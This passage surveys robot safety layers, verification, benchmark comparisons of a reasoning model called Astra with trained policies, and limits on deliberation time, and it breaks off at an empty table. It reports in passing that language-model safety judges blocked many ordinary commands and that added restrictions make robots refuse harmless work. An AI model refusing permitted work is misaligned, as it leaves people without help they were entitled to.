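Dennis illustrates the method with an agent that has two rules, one to stop if there is an obstacle and one to follow the path if there is one. Perception software reduces the sensor readings to two beliefs, whether there is an obstacle and whether there is a path, so there are only four combinations. A *model checker* is a program that checks all of them. If a programmer puts the path rule first by mistake, the model checker finds the case with both a path and an obstacle, in which the robot drives on. Once the programmer swaps the rules, every case passes, which proves that the agent will try to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle.

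The proof does not cover the camera or the brakes. If the camera misses a glass door, the robot can drive into it without violating the property. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues accept this, since nobody can prove that a robot's action will have the intended effect in the real world. They verify the agent's choices given its beliefs, and treat the truth of those beliefs as a separate matter. This division helps investigators after an accident. If a verified agent puts tea on a laptop, they can rule out the possibility that it believed the laptop was there and had a rule against putting tea on it. They can look for the fault in perception, in the arm, or in the designers' list of things that count as bad.

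As in planning, the number of combinations grows quickly, although model checkers can avoid trying every one. Engineers also have to model how the agent's processes run concurrently if they want to catch faults such as the deadlock that stopped Remote Agent in flight.

A bigger obstacle is that the method needs a decision-maker with explicit rules, and a foundation model has no list of beliefs and rules for a model checker to work through. In MIRI's interview *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher said that separate decision modules seemed to be spreading in aerospace and car-making, but he was unsure about robotics. Engineers could still put a small verified agent between the foundation model and the robot's skills to refuse any step it believed to be unsafe.

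### Checking plans that a model writes

Several recent systems do something similar for plans written by language models. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which screens a command before the robot plans anything. A language model first lists possible hazards related to the task, the surroundings and the person the robot is serving. The software then matches each hazard to a human-written template and applies fixed rules. It rejects a command with a severe hazard that nothing can prevent, such as throwing a knife at someone. If it lacks critical information or has no template for a hazard, it defers to a person. Otherwise it authorises the command.

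An authorised command comes with a *task safety contract*, which has three parts. Invariants must hold throughout, guards must hold before particular actions, and abort conditions stop the robot at once. For the tea, an invariant might keep the cup upright, a guard might require 20 centimetres between the chosen spot and any electronics, and an abort condition might be a child within reach of the cup. The software works out the state after each step of the plan and checks it against the contract using Z3, a solver that decides whether logical conditions can hold together. If the four-step plan from the second section ends with the cup 5 centimetres from a laptop, the check fails at the last step. The planner may try to repair the plan, but SafeGate rejects the command after a set number of failures.

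Obi and colleagues tested the screening stage on 230 commands. They compared it with two language models that judged the commands directly and with two earlier constraint-based systems, SELP and RoboGuard.

| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% |
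| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% |

The language models were safe mainly because they held back so many ordinary commands. SafeGate did much better, apparently because fixed rules, rather than the model's general caution, made the final decision. In a separate simulation, it blocked all 30 hazardous tasks. However, the first test included only 100 unsafe commands, so even with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, far above one in a billion. SafeGate also asked for clarification on only 28.3% of the ambiguous commands, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o alone.

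These figures do not measure the contracts or the solver. Obi and colleagues tried both on a real robot but reported no success rates. The response to a violation may also be too crude for a home. Once SafeGate's monitor halts the robot, it rejects every later action, so a robot halted while holding a cup of hot tea cannot put it down.

*RoboSafe* (2025) relies more on a foundation model. A vision-language model writes short logical rules based on the scene, and ordinary software runs them as code before each action. Some rules concern the present situation. For example, turning on a microwave is usually harmless, but not if there is a metal fork inside. Others concern the order of events, such as a requirement to turn off a stove within two steps of turning it on. In one test, the system blocked a robot from pouring water on a laptop, which is close to what the tea robot needs.

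In simulation, robots without protection carried out 84.11% of hazardous instructions, and RoboSafe reduced this to 4.78%. Success on safe tasks fell by about 7 percentage points, to 89%. AgentSpec, which uses rules written by people, interfered slightly less with safe tasks, but robots using it still carried out about two-thirds of the hazardous instructions. On long tasks, RoboSafe raised the share of safe plans from 10% to only 36.67%. All these robots used GPT-4o, so newer models might be safer even without protection. The trials on a real arm covered just two dangerous actions.

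The results support checking each action against its context, but they give weaker support to the fourth view as its defenders state it. In RoboSafe, the vision-language model both describes the scene and writes the rules. An engineer can read a rule afterwards, but nobody has checked it in advance, so the code will enforce it even if it is wrong. SafeGate leaves more of the process to people, but its fixed rules will miss any hazard that its language model fails to list.

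### What standards and law require

Standards bodies have long required separate safety functions for industrial robots. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for these machines, incorporates guidance on robots that share a space with people, which ISO had previously published separately. One method in it, speed and separation monitoring, adds the person's movement to the stopping-distance calculation. The robot in the earlier example takes 0.95 seconds to react and stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 1.52 metres in that time, so the robot has to start braking when they are about 2.4 metres apart. If the robot is moving at only 0.3 m/s, it needs about 0.64 metres. To hand over a cup, it has to come closer still, so it must limit its force instead of relying on distance. ISO 10218 does not cover home robots. ISO 13482, from which Obi and colleagues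 adapted their hazard categories, covers personal care robots.

Hobbs and colleagues describe ASTM F3269, the first standard on runtime assurance itself, which covers unmanned aircraft and began with the Simplex architecture. It offers manufacturers a route to certification even when traditional methods cannot verify the main controller.

Other documents focus on the argument for safety rather than on a particular design. UL 4600, a standard mainly for driverless vehicles, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use. That use includes the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system is designed and approved to work. The University of York's SACE guidance explains how to build such a case for autonomous systems in complex environments, and requires developers to consider what the system will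 do outside its intended conditions. This matters for a home robot because a checked layer may itself depend on assumptions about lighting, floors or the people nearby. Neither document requires Simplex, but a small component with a proof is much easier to defend in a safety case than a large model with good test scores.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation makes part of this view law. It applies from 20 January 2027, as corrected in 2023. Machines that change their own behaviour and work with some autonomy must not act beyond their defined task and movement space. If a safety component uses machine learning and changes its own behaviour, an independent body has to assess it. A guardrail like RoboSafe, which adds new rules to its memory as it works, could well need this assessment if a manufacturer relied on it for safety. The regulation doesn't forbid learned safety layers, but it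 gives manufacturers a reason to keep the safety layer fixed and simple.

### A phone in the water

Suppose a robot clearing a kitchen picks up a phone and lowers it gently into a sink full of water. A safety layer that checks only distance from people, speed and force will not intervene, because the robot stays within all three limits. The layer would also let the robot put a cup of tea on a laptop. A full cup weighs about half a kilogram and presses on the keyboard with a force of about 5 newtons, and the robot must be allowed the same force to put the cup on a desk. To prevent either accident, the layer has to distinguish a phone from a sponge and a keyboard from bare wood. That requires perception and general knowledge, which are what make the main controller so hard to check.

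Defenders can reply that the layer should prevent only the worst physical harm. Limits on force and speed can keep a robot from crushing a hand without any knowledge of phones, and a ruined phone is only a nuisance. This is a good reason to have such limits, but injuries can also depend on what an object is, and the limits would not stop a robot from gently handing a toddler a bottle of bleach.

Another reply is to stack several layers. Hobbs and colleagues describe drones with separate monitors for basic stability, guidance, route planning and task assignment. A home robot could likewise have a proven limit on its speed near people, a verified agent that refuses forbidden combinations such as electronics and water, and a foundation model that looks for anything unusual. The agent's rule about water would be simple enough to prove, but it would still depend on an image recogniser to identify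 the phone. As in Dennis and Fisher's work, the proof would show that the agent chooses correctly given its beliefs, and testing would have to establish whether those beliefs are accurate.

Designers can limit the damage from a mistaken belief by letting the foundation model add restrictions but never remove them. If the model mistakes a phone for a sponge, the robot will still put the phone in water, but the model can't switch off the limits that protect people's hands. The drawback is that the robot will sometimes refuse harmless work, such as washing a sponge that the model has mistaken for a phone. Auto GCAS's designers had good reason to worry about this problem.

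## Whether run-time reasoning helps in unfamiliar settings

A safety layer can keep a robot from hurting anyone, but the robot also has to choose useful actions to complete a task such as bringing tea to a desk. It has to do this even in situations that neither its designers nor its trainers prepared it for. Defenders of trained policies expect sufficiently varied training to cover most of these situations, while defenders of foundation models expect a robot to do better if it also reasons at run time about what to do.

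A setting can be unfamiliar because the instruction, the objects or the room are new, or because something unexpected happens during the task, such as a kitchen door swinging shut. Researchers have tested new instructions and objects far more often than unexpected events. Much of the evidence dates from the autumn of 2026, when several groups had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control robots and compared it with trained policies.

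### Astra against trained policies

The most lopsided result comes from RoboLab, a simulated benchmark that supplies no training data for its tasks. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* reports five trials on each of ten tasks, in which a single arm mostly had to pick out and place objects or stack blocks in a given order. Astra succeeded in 49 of the 50 trials. Three trained policies did much worse, with 18 successes for pi-0.5 and 18 and 17 for the other two. All three had learned from a separate collection of robot recordings, so the tasks were new to them.

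Astra's 62-point lead over pi-0.5 is too wide to be due to chance, but the choice of tasks may explain part of it. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that Astra scored 57.1% on RoboLab, while FLUX 3 Action, the best published rival, scored 42.9%. This lead is only 14 percentage points, partly because FLUX 3 Action is stronger than pi-0.5. Astra scored 69.2% when it could take up to ten times as many steps, but FLUX 3 Action was not given the extra steps.

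RoboDojo is more informative about unfamiliar tasks because its developers provide demonstrations for 34 of its 42 tasks and none for the other eight, the "open" group. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Astra 50 times on every task. It averaged 22.48%, ahead of all 40 public policies, but results differ enormously from group to group.

| Task group | Demonstrations for training | Astra | Best of the nine policies ranked next |
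|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Yes | 30.50% | 17.00% |
| Precision | Yes | 4.00% | 20.42% |
| Long tasks | Yes | 8.25% | 32.25% |
| Memory | Yes | 38.67% | 47.44% |
| Open | None | 31.00% | 4.25% |

The trained policies lead in three of the four groups for which they had demonstrations, but almost completely fail in the open group, for which they had none. There, Astra aligned blocks correctly in 50% of trials and solved an equation in 40%, while no publicly available policy ever completed either task. This is probably the best benchmark evidence that a reasoning model helps a robot do tasks it wasn't prepared for.

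Astra's failures have more to do with controlling its hands. In a mahjong task, Zhang and colleagues observed it choosing the tile that matched its opponent's, but it completed none of its 50 trials, while the best trained policy completed 90%. *HandsOn* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands with many joints, found the same gap between strategy and execution. The model's notes contained sensible strategies, but it succeeded in only 4.3% of tests with changed objects or arrangements, and in none that required it to combine skills.

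Trained policies are also improving quickly where demonstrations exist. Cai and colleagues report that a policy called Awomo-0.5 had reached 29.6% on RoboDojo by 12 October. It was roughly level with Astra on the generalisation tasks and far ahead on precision.

A robot in an unfamiliar setting will make mistakes, so it also matters whether it can recover from them. A small error can, for example, push a trained policy into situations that its recordings don't cover. In *AgentRoboCritic*, Du, Kuang and colleagues (2026) collected runs from 12 benchmarks in which Astra had stated the immediate aim of each action, and judged whether each action achieved its aim. Almost half of the successful runs (49.8%) included at least one failed action, and Astra eventually corrected 57.7% of its failed actions. The method cannot easily produce a comparable figure for trained policies, because they don't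 state an aim for each action.

Du and colleagues also report that a wrong choice of object, category or order accounts for only 0.2% of the failures. This is weak evidence that Astra rarely makes such mistakes, because the judge compared each action with Astra's own stated aim. If Astra aimed for the wrong cup and grasped it cleanly, the action counted as a success.

### What else differs between the models

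None of these results isolates the effect of reasoning. Astra is much larger than pi-0.5, and OpenAI trained it on a far broader range of material. It may do better on the open tasks because it reads instructions better or recognises more objects, and it might keep much of that advantage if it acted without reasoning first. Zhang and colleagues also gave Astra a written description of each task and its scoring stages, which the public policies never received. Most of the simulators paused while Astra was reasoning, so slow decisions did not lower its scores.

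Zhang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-Flash with the same controls, the same kind of task descriptions and the same medium reasoning effort. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.88% and DeepSeek-Flash 1.92%. Both could reason before every movement, so reasoning is not enough by itself. Something else in Astra, perhaps its grasp of space and distance, must account for most of the difference between these models. Astra's reasoning may still help, but only because of that other ability. Testing this would require varying the reasoning while keeping the model the same.

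### Changing only the amount of reasoning

*From Reasoning to Action* (2026) tested six general-purpose models on LIBERO-10, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Each model attempted 100 episodes at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Astra did best, with a 44% success rate at high effort. GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate rose from 24% to 33% with more effort, but Claude Opus 5's fell from 12% at medium effort to 6% at high, and GPT-6 Luna failed every episode.

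The paper concludes that more effort generally helps, but how much depends on the model. The changes for individual models are weak evidence either way. If effort made no difference, a change as large as Sol's would still occur by chance about one time in six, and one as large as Claude's about one time in seven.

In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), Astra completed an easier task, a small assembly job, in all five trials at each level of effort, so more reasoning could not raise its success rate. Its average time was between nine and ten minutes at each level. The choice of model mattered more on this task than how long the model reasoned, since GPT-5.6 Terra, at high effort, succeeded in only one of five trials.

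*Gemini Robotics 1.5* makes a cleaner comparison on physical robots, testing Google DeepMind's action model with its written reasoning trace on and off. The robots attempted multi-step tasks, such as opening three drawers in a set order or putting each fruit on the plate of the same colour. Testers alternated between the two versions on the same robot so that changes in conditions affected both. The robots made considerably more progress on these tasks with the trace on.

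That is good evidence that reasoning helps a robot put steps in order. It is weaker evidence that reasoning helps in unfamiliar settings, since most of the tasks were new combinations of simpler ones. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of reasoning, because a model that has learned to act on a written trace may do worse when the trace is removed than a model trained without one.

Google also varied how much the orchestrator, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, could write before answering questions about physical scenes. Its scores rose when it could write more, and they rose more on questions about images and videos than on pointing at places. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved much less with the same increase. Longer reasoning seems to help with physical problems mainly when the model is already good at them, although these tests only involved answering questions, and no robot moved.

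### Learning to reason and reasoning while acting

A policy can benefit from reasoning in training even if it never reasons while it acts. The best-known experiments on this use *embodied chain-of-thought*, which Zawalski and colleagues introduced in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024). They trained a policy so that before each action it writes a plan, the current subtask, the direction of the next movement, and the positions of the gripper and nearby objects. On tasks meant to test generalisation, this raised the success rate of OpenVLA, a leading open policy at the time, by 28 percentage points without extra robot recordings.

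The gain is large and appeared in unfamiliar settings, but it may not come from run-time reasoning, because the new policy both trained on reasoning text and wrote it while acting. Chen and colleagues separated these two factors in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025). Some of their policies learned from reasoning text but did not write any while acting. These still did significantly better than policies that had never seen such text, and ran about three times as fast as a policy that writes out all its reasoning.

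Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training. A network trained to name the next subtask and locate the cup learns features that also help it move the arm. Chen and colleagues found that run-time reasoning also helped, because a policy that could refer to its written reasoning made better use of those features.

Results from world-action models suggest something similar. Cai and colleagues cite Fast-WAM, which found that most of the benefit comes from learning to predict video, rather than from predicting the future during the task. Both results support the old idea that training can compile deliberation into quick responses. However, they come from fairly small policies, and a short description of the scene is much simpler reasoning than Astra's. They do not show whether training could also compile the reasoning a robot needs when its plan has just failed.

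### When a reasoning model supervises a trained policy

Another approach keeps the trained policy unchanged and adds a reasoning model to supervise it. Cai and colleagues did this on the RoboDojo benchmark, with Astra as the reasoning model and a version of pi-0.5 trained on the benchmark's tasks as the policy.

| Arrangement | Success rate |
|---|---|
| pi-0.5 alone | 6.91% |
| Astra sets subgoals, and pi-0.5 carries them out unchecked | 5.83% |
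| Astra alone | 15.56% |
| Astra reviews each movement that pi-0.5 proposes | 23.61% |
| Astra reviews four movements at a time | 25.83% |
| Astra alone, after studying demonstrations | 29.67% |
| Astra reviews pi-0.5's movements, after studying demonstrations | 54.17% |

Subgoals from Astra did not improve pi-0.5's performance. Performance improved when Astra reviewed each proposed movement and could accept, change or reject it. Reviewing four movements at a time worked at least as well as reviewing each one, and used about a third as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). The pair's success rate of 25.83% is slightly higher than the sum of their separate rates, so together they may have solved tasks that neither could solve alone, although a margin that small could be due to chance. In the first section's terms, run-time reasoning seems to have helped more with monitoring than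 with planning.

Astra alone scored lower here than the 22.48% that Zhang and colleagues measured, probably because the two groups used different control software and instructions. This difference is a reason to compare scores within this table rather than across studies.

The last two rows also show how much a reasoning model gains from preparation. Before the test, Astra studied recordings of each task and wrote itself notes, reference movements and small programs, which nearly doubled its success rate. The gain shrinks as the tasks become less like the recordings. For the open tasks, Astra had only notes based on other tasks, and Cai and colleagues found that its success rate was lower there than in any other group, even with ten times the usual number of steps. Across 340 matched trials, Zhang and colleagues saw no overall benefit from a single demonstration, so the way a model studies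 its examples must matter as well.

Supervision helps most when the trained policy already suits the task. The Galbot team, which ran the ten-task RoboLab test, also tested Astra on ten RoboDojo tasks. Astra succeeded in 13 of 50 trials alone and in 24 when it supervised a pi-0.5 trained on those tasks. On RoboLab, where pi-0.5 had no such training, supervising it lowered Astra's score from 49 to 46. The difference is small, but the team suggests that Astra may have used up its decisions correcting poor proposals.

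The clearest example of the two working together involved robot hands. The Galbot team trained pi-0.5 on 100 demonstrations for each of ten tasks and scored progress out of 100. Alone, pi-0.5 averaged 44.2 and Astra 16.6, but together they averaged 61.6. Astra changed only about 12% of the steps, most often after a missed grasp, a dropped object or a failed placement. It was less dependable at recognising success, and in one trial it reported that an egg lying on its side was upright.

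*Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports a similar advantage for a separate supervisor. On the eight long tasks described earlier, the action model alone had a progress score of at most 44%, even with its reasoning trace. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as orchestrator, the scores were often near 80%. The orchestrator is also a second, larger model, so this comparison has the same confound as the Astra studies.

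### Beyond the simulated tabletop

Most of these experiments took place on a simulated table, but the Galbot team also tested Astra on navigation. It followed spoken-style route instructions in 92% of 50 episodes and found a named object in 82%, beating the trained navigation policies in the same comparison, though it often took long detours while searching. It failed all five attempts at a simulated obstacle course for which it had to generate the detailed body movements.

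Astra did better with a simulated humanoid when it only had to send commands to separately trained controllers that handled the body movements. The Galbot team found that it beat the published results of the comparison learning methods on 13 of 30 tasks. The controllers account for part of this result, so it does not show how much the reasoning contributed.

Cai and colleagues then tried Astra on eight physical robots, with written guidance from people but no demonstrations. It succeeded in 17 of 18 trials of picking up and placing rigid objects, in 9 of 23 trials of navigation and search with one mobile robot, and in none of 11 attempts to insert a plug.

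Reasoning can produce useful actions that a policy would rarely learn from recordings. In one trial, a two-armed robot was holding a flower over a vase, and the camera on its wrist could not see the vase's mouth. Astra moved the free arm until its camera had a clear view, and then inserted the flower. People who make recordings usually watch the scene with their own eyes, so they have no reason to move a camera. Zhang and colleagues saw the same behaviour in simulation, but they had recommended it in their instructions.

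The closest match to the home robot's problem is a simulated apartment that Cai and colleagues built as a prototype for future tests. Requests describe a need, such as breakfast, and the robot has to find out how the appliances work. Astra opened the fridge to put milk away, then started carrying fruit and left the door open for nearly eight minutes. In another run, it stood where the open fridge door kept its free arm from reaching the bacon. When it let go of the handle to reach in, the door swung shut. It also kept pushing the handle of an unfamiliar tap, which needed to be turned, until the sink overflowed.

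These are a few selected failures, with no success rates and no trained policy for comparison, but they still count against the strongest claims for run-time reasoning. A person who couldn't close a tap by pushing it would soon try turning it, whereas Astra kept adjusting the same motion. Astra did better on a benchmark task that involved folding a pair of glasses. After failing within the usual number of steps, it approached from the side, tested its grip with a small lift and folded them. It isn't clear what determines whether Astra changes its approach or repeats itself.

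### An experiment that could settle the question

In the existing tests, conditions rarely change during a task except through the robot's own mistakes. In a better experiment, researchers would shut the door after the robot has picked up the tea, or put a laptop on the spot where it has chosen to set the tea down, and would keep timing the robot while it thinks.

It would also use a single model. Researchers could train it on the same recordings and the same reasoning text, but leave out the text at random, so that the model learns to act both with and without it. They would then switch reasoning on or off in familiar and unfamiliar settings. The quantity of interest is

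Δ = (success with reasoning − success without) in unfamiliar settings − (success with reasoning − success without) in familiar settings.

If Δ is clearly positive, reasoning helps the robot more in settings further from its training. If reasoning is useful but helps equally in both settings, Δ is near zero. Testing a third version of the model, trained with more varied recordings in place of the reasoning text, would show whether the same effort would have been better spent on training.

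The experiment would need many more trials than most of the studies above. With success rates near 45%, an 80% chance of detecting a Δ of 10 percentage points requires about 780 trials in each of the four conditions, or roughly 3,100 in all. That is feasible in simulation, where Zhang and colleagues ran 2,100 trials for Astra alone. Trials on physical robots would be slow and expensive, so researchers could probably repeat only some of the conditions on them.

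Current evidence suggests Δ would be positive for new instructions and for mistakes the robot can see and undo, and close to zero for tasks that depend on precise contact, such as inserting a plug. The studies give little basis for predicting Δ for surprises like the shut door. Astra's recoveries from its own errors are encouraging, but the tap and the fridge door are closer to what a robot would meet in a kitchen.

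## How much time a robot can spend thinking

In most of the simulated tests above, the simulation paused while Astra reasoned. In a real kitchen, the tea cools, doors swing shut and children run in while the robot decides what to do. More reasoning can improve a decision, but the situation may change before the robot acts.

The economist Herbert Simon studied *bounded rationality*, meaning how people and firms decide with limited time and thinking ability. One method he explored is to stop at the first option that meets a preset standard. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* explains that no machine can achieve the older ideal of perfect rationality outside trivial settings, because it requires the best possible action at every instant and choosing an action takes time to compute. Many AI programs are instead designed to eventually find the action that would have been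 best when they started. A chess program of this kind picks the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

### The value of thinking a little longer

In the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a rule for when to stop. As Russell describes it in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, the program keeps choosing the computation with the highest expected benefit minus cost. When no computation has a positive net value, it makes the move that currently looks best. Zilberstein (1994), in *Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms*, applies the rule to robots. The *value of computation* (VOC) of thinking for a further time Δt is

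VOC = V(t + Δt) − V(t) − Cost(t, t + Δt),

where V(t) is the expected value of the decision the robot would make at time t, and Cost is the harm the delay does. The robot should keep thinking while VOC is positive.

Suppose the robot with the tea assigns a probability of 0.13, as in the earlier example, to something being on its chosen spot on the desk. Putting the cup on a clear spot is worth 10, and putting it on top of something is worth −20. A side table is certainly clear but harder for the owner to reach, so using it is worth 5. These values are all invented. If the robot acts now, the desk has an expected value of 0.87 × 10 − 0.13 × 20 = 6.1, which is higher than the side table's 5.

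Suppose two more seconds of studying the camera images would settle whether the spot is clear. The robot would then use the desk if the spot is clear and the side table otherwise, for an expected value of 0.87 × 10 + 0.13 × 5 = 9.35, a gain of 3.25. If each second of delay reduces the value by 0.5, because the tea is cooling and the owner is waiting, VOC is 3.25 − 1 = 2.25 and the robot should think. If a child is running towards the hot cup and each second reduces the value by 5, VOC is 3.25 − 10 = −6.75 and the robot should act immediately.

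All of the gain comes from the chance that the robot will change its choice. In Russell's analysis, a computation in general has no value if none of its possible results would change the action. The next table varies the robot's initial belief, with delay at 0.5 per second.

| Probability that the spot is occupied | Best choice now | Gain from two seconds' thought | VOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Desk | 0.50 | −0.50 |
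| 0.13 | Desk | 3.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.50 | Side table | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.90 | Side table | 0.50 | −0.50 |

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) prove in *Selecting Computations* that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. When the probability is 0.13, perfect information is worth 3.25, so if each second of thinking costs 0.5, the robot should think for no more than 6.5 seconds on average.

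The rule is hard to apply because a robot has to estimate what a line of thought will yield before following it. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing the best computations is often harder than solving the original problem. A common shortcut is to compare acting now with taking one more step before acting. Hay and colleagues note that this tends to stop deliberation too early, since it often takes several steps to change a decision. For example, a robot that needs three looks to recognise a closed grey laptop may expect no benefit from the first. Zilberstein proves that the shortcut is optimal for very small steps if extra thought brings steadily diminishing gains and delay never becomes less harmful. But a model's reasoning may bring no gain until it finds the mistake in its plan.

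Recent work extends the rule to language models. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the value of computation to their reasoning. *Cognitive Friction* (2026) deals with AI agents that use software tools. It criticises earlier methods for assigning a fixed penalty to gathering information, and instead makes the penalty grow with delay. A robot also needs a changing penalty, because a second matters more when the child is one metre away than when she is five metres away.

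### Algorithms that can stop at any moment

An *anytime algorithm* gradually improves its answer and can return a usable one whenever it is interrupted. UPOM, the planner that took about a second per choice on the Mobipick robot, works this way.

Zilberstein describes a simulated robot whose planner quickly finds a rough path to the goal and then replans one stretch at a time in more detail. The planner found paths about 10% longer than the shortest one in roughly 30% of the time a standard search took. The robot could set off with only a rough path because its lower-level software used the plan as a guide and handled the details. The system decided when to stop planning by using a *performance profile*, a curve that shows the expected quality of the answer for each amount of computing time. Designers can also use these curves to work out beforehand how to divide a given amount of time between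 vision and planning.

Other programs, which Zilberstein calls *contract algorithms*, must be given a time limit in advance and may produce nothing if they are stopped early. Software can make a contract algorithm interruptible by running it for one second, then two, four and eight, and keeping the last finished answer. An interruption just before the fifteenth second leaves the answer from the four-second run, so the robot has spent nearly four times as long as that answer needed. A factor of four is the theoretical worst case, but one diagnostic system that Zilberstein reports slowed down by a factor of only about two.

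A contract algorithm is good enough when the robot can predict how the value of an answer will change over time, as in a game of chess. On a highway, where the robot can't predict this, it needs an interruptible algorithm and has to keep checking whether further thought is worthwhile. Foundation models that reason in text before issuing a command are closer to contract algorithms, since an unfinished reasoning trace may contain nothing the robot can execute. A designer could reduce this problem by having the model choose a safe provisional action first and revise it if time allows.

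### How slow reasoning robots are

Du and colleagues timed Astra and pi-0.5 on 74 matched tasks, from when the model received its latest observation to the start of its next action. Astra's median was 31.9 seconds, with the middle half of the tasks between 4.8 and 46.8 seconds. Pi-0.5 took 0.11 seconds, so Astra took about 290 times as long. That ratio exaggerates the difference in working speed, because one of Astra's commands can cover much more movement than one of pi-0.5's.

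Times for whole tasks are a fairer guide. Zhou and colleagues found that Astra, run at high reasoning effort, averaged 7.82 minutes per episode on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. That was 8.6 to 9.1 times as long as starVLA, a family of trained policies, which therefore took a little under a minute. On RoboDojo, Astra took 28.43 minutes, more than ten times as long. Zhou and colleagues caution that the settings were not directly comparable, but the ratios were similar on two other benchmarks. On physical robots, repeated attempts and corrections sometimes stretched a task to about 20 minutes.

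At 1.5 m/s, the speed in the earlier braking example, a robot would travel 48 metres during one of Astra's median decisions and 17 centimetres during one of pi-0.5's. Few houses have 48 metres of clear floor, so a robot with Astra as its only controller would have to stand still between movements. In the tea example, the robot would lose 16 points by waiting 31.9 seconds and gain 3.25, even with no child in the room.

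### Ways to keep moving while thinking

The most common approach is to run a slow reasoner above a fast controller. The reasoner can then plan the next step while the controller carries out the current one, as in Gemini Robotics ER 2, which avoids what Hansen and Xu call "stop-and-think" pauses. If each step takes 10 seconds to perform and 4 seconds to plan, a robot that alternates between the two needs 14 seconds per step, while one that overlaps them needs 10. If planning takes 32 seconds, overlapping reduces the time per step from 42 seconds to 32, but the robot still stands idle for 22 of them.

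A robot that plans its next step while still carrying out the current one also has to predict how the current step will end. If the robot drops the cup, its plan for putting the cup down is useless, so it needs to check the scene again before it starts the next step. The theory in *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) assumes that an agent plans only while doing nothing, and leaves thinking during action to future work.

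Developers can also run the model on the robot, as Google did with a small version of its action model. This removes the delay of sending images to a data centre and lets the robot keep working if the connection fails. But the robot's battery and computer limit the size of the model, so running on board suits a fast policy better than a large reasoning model.

Another option is to reason beforehand and store the results, as Schoppers did with his universal plans. Russell and Subramanian take this idea further with *bounded optimality*. Designers look for the program that will perform best on the robot's actual hardware in the situations it is likely to meet, so the robot does not have to find the ideal amount of thought for each decision. A robot could also reason ahead in its spare time. While it crosses the hall, the orchestrator could work out what to do if the kitchen door swings shut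 and store the answer for the faster controller. This works only for events that a person or model has predicted in time.

A robot can stop whenever it needs to think. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes work once the area is clear. Delay matters less when a robot is stationary, so it may be worth using reasoning that would be too slow for a moving robot.

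### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is a good default for a wheeled robot with an empty gripper in a quiet room, but in traffic it can cause a collision. Stalled robotaxis have already blocked streets. If a driverless car stops for 32 seconds to make a decision in a lane where a vehicle passes every three seconds, about ten vehicles have to brake or swerve around it.

A drone with rotors can hover while it thinks, but hovering uses power. With 20 minutes of battery left, it could make about 37 decisions of that length before it had to land, if it did nothing else. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its balance to stand still, so cutting power to its motors makes it fall. If the robot with the tea stands still, it leaves a hot cup in people's way.

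The safe default therefore depends on the machine and its situation. A car may need to pull over, a drone to land, and the tea robot to put the cup on the nearest surface known to be clear. This manoeuvre has to be ready before the robot needs it, like the simple controller in a Simplex system. The robot also has to keep checking that the manoeuvre is still possible, because a car that drives onto a bridge with no hard shoulder, for instance, can no longer pull over.

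### Which tasks leave time to reason

The times in this table are rough estimates for typical cases.

| Situation | Time before delay does harm | What can decide in that time |
|---|---|---|
| A rover chooses its next rock | Hours | A reasoning model, or people on Earth |
| A robot tidies an empty kitchen | Minutes | A slow reasoning model |
| A robot looks for a place to put hot tea | Several seconds | A faster reasoning model, or a short search |
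| A person steps in front of a moving robot | About a second | A trained policy or a safety filter |
| A cup slips from the gripper | About a tenth of a second | The gripper's own controller |

One job can include several of these situations. A robot tidying a kitchen has plenty of time to decide where things belong, but only a moment to react if a glass starts to roll off the counter. Robots therefore need a way to interrupt their reasoning.

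Faster models would make reasoning worthwhile in more situations. If Astra were ten times faster, its median decision would take 3.2 seconds. In the tea example, the robot would lose 1.6 points to that delay and gain 3.25 from reasoning, so it should think before putting the cup down. But the limit that Hay and colleagues proved also means that more steps of reasoning can be worth taking when each step takes less time. Designers might use the extra speed for longer reasoning, and the delay would then shrink by less than a factor of ten.

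At a hundred times its present speed, Astra would decide in about 0.32 seconds, and a robot moving at 1.5 m/s would travel about half a metre in that time. That might be fast enough to steer around a person who gives some warning. A dropped cup would fall just as far in that time, so the gripper would still need its own fast controller.

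## Whether a robot's stated reasons are its real reasons

A robot with time to reason can usually state its reasons, either as the steps of a plan or as text that a model writes before the robot moves. Its owner and anyone investigating an accident will be inclined to treat those reasons as the cause of what it did. Whether they are right depends on what it means to call an action justified, and people use that word in three senses.

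An action is *sound* if it follows from the robot's model and goal, which is roughly what Ingrand and Ghallab require of deliberation. A stated reason is *faithful* if it is what produced the action. It is *acceptable* if the person hearing it can rightly accept it, which requires both a good reason and some way for the person to check it. In each of these versions of the tea errand, only one of these three properties holds.

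| What the robot does and reports | Sound | Faithful | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
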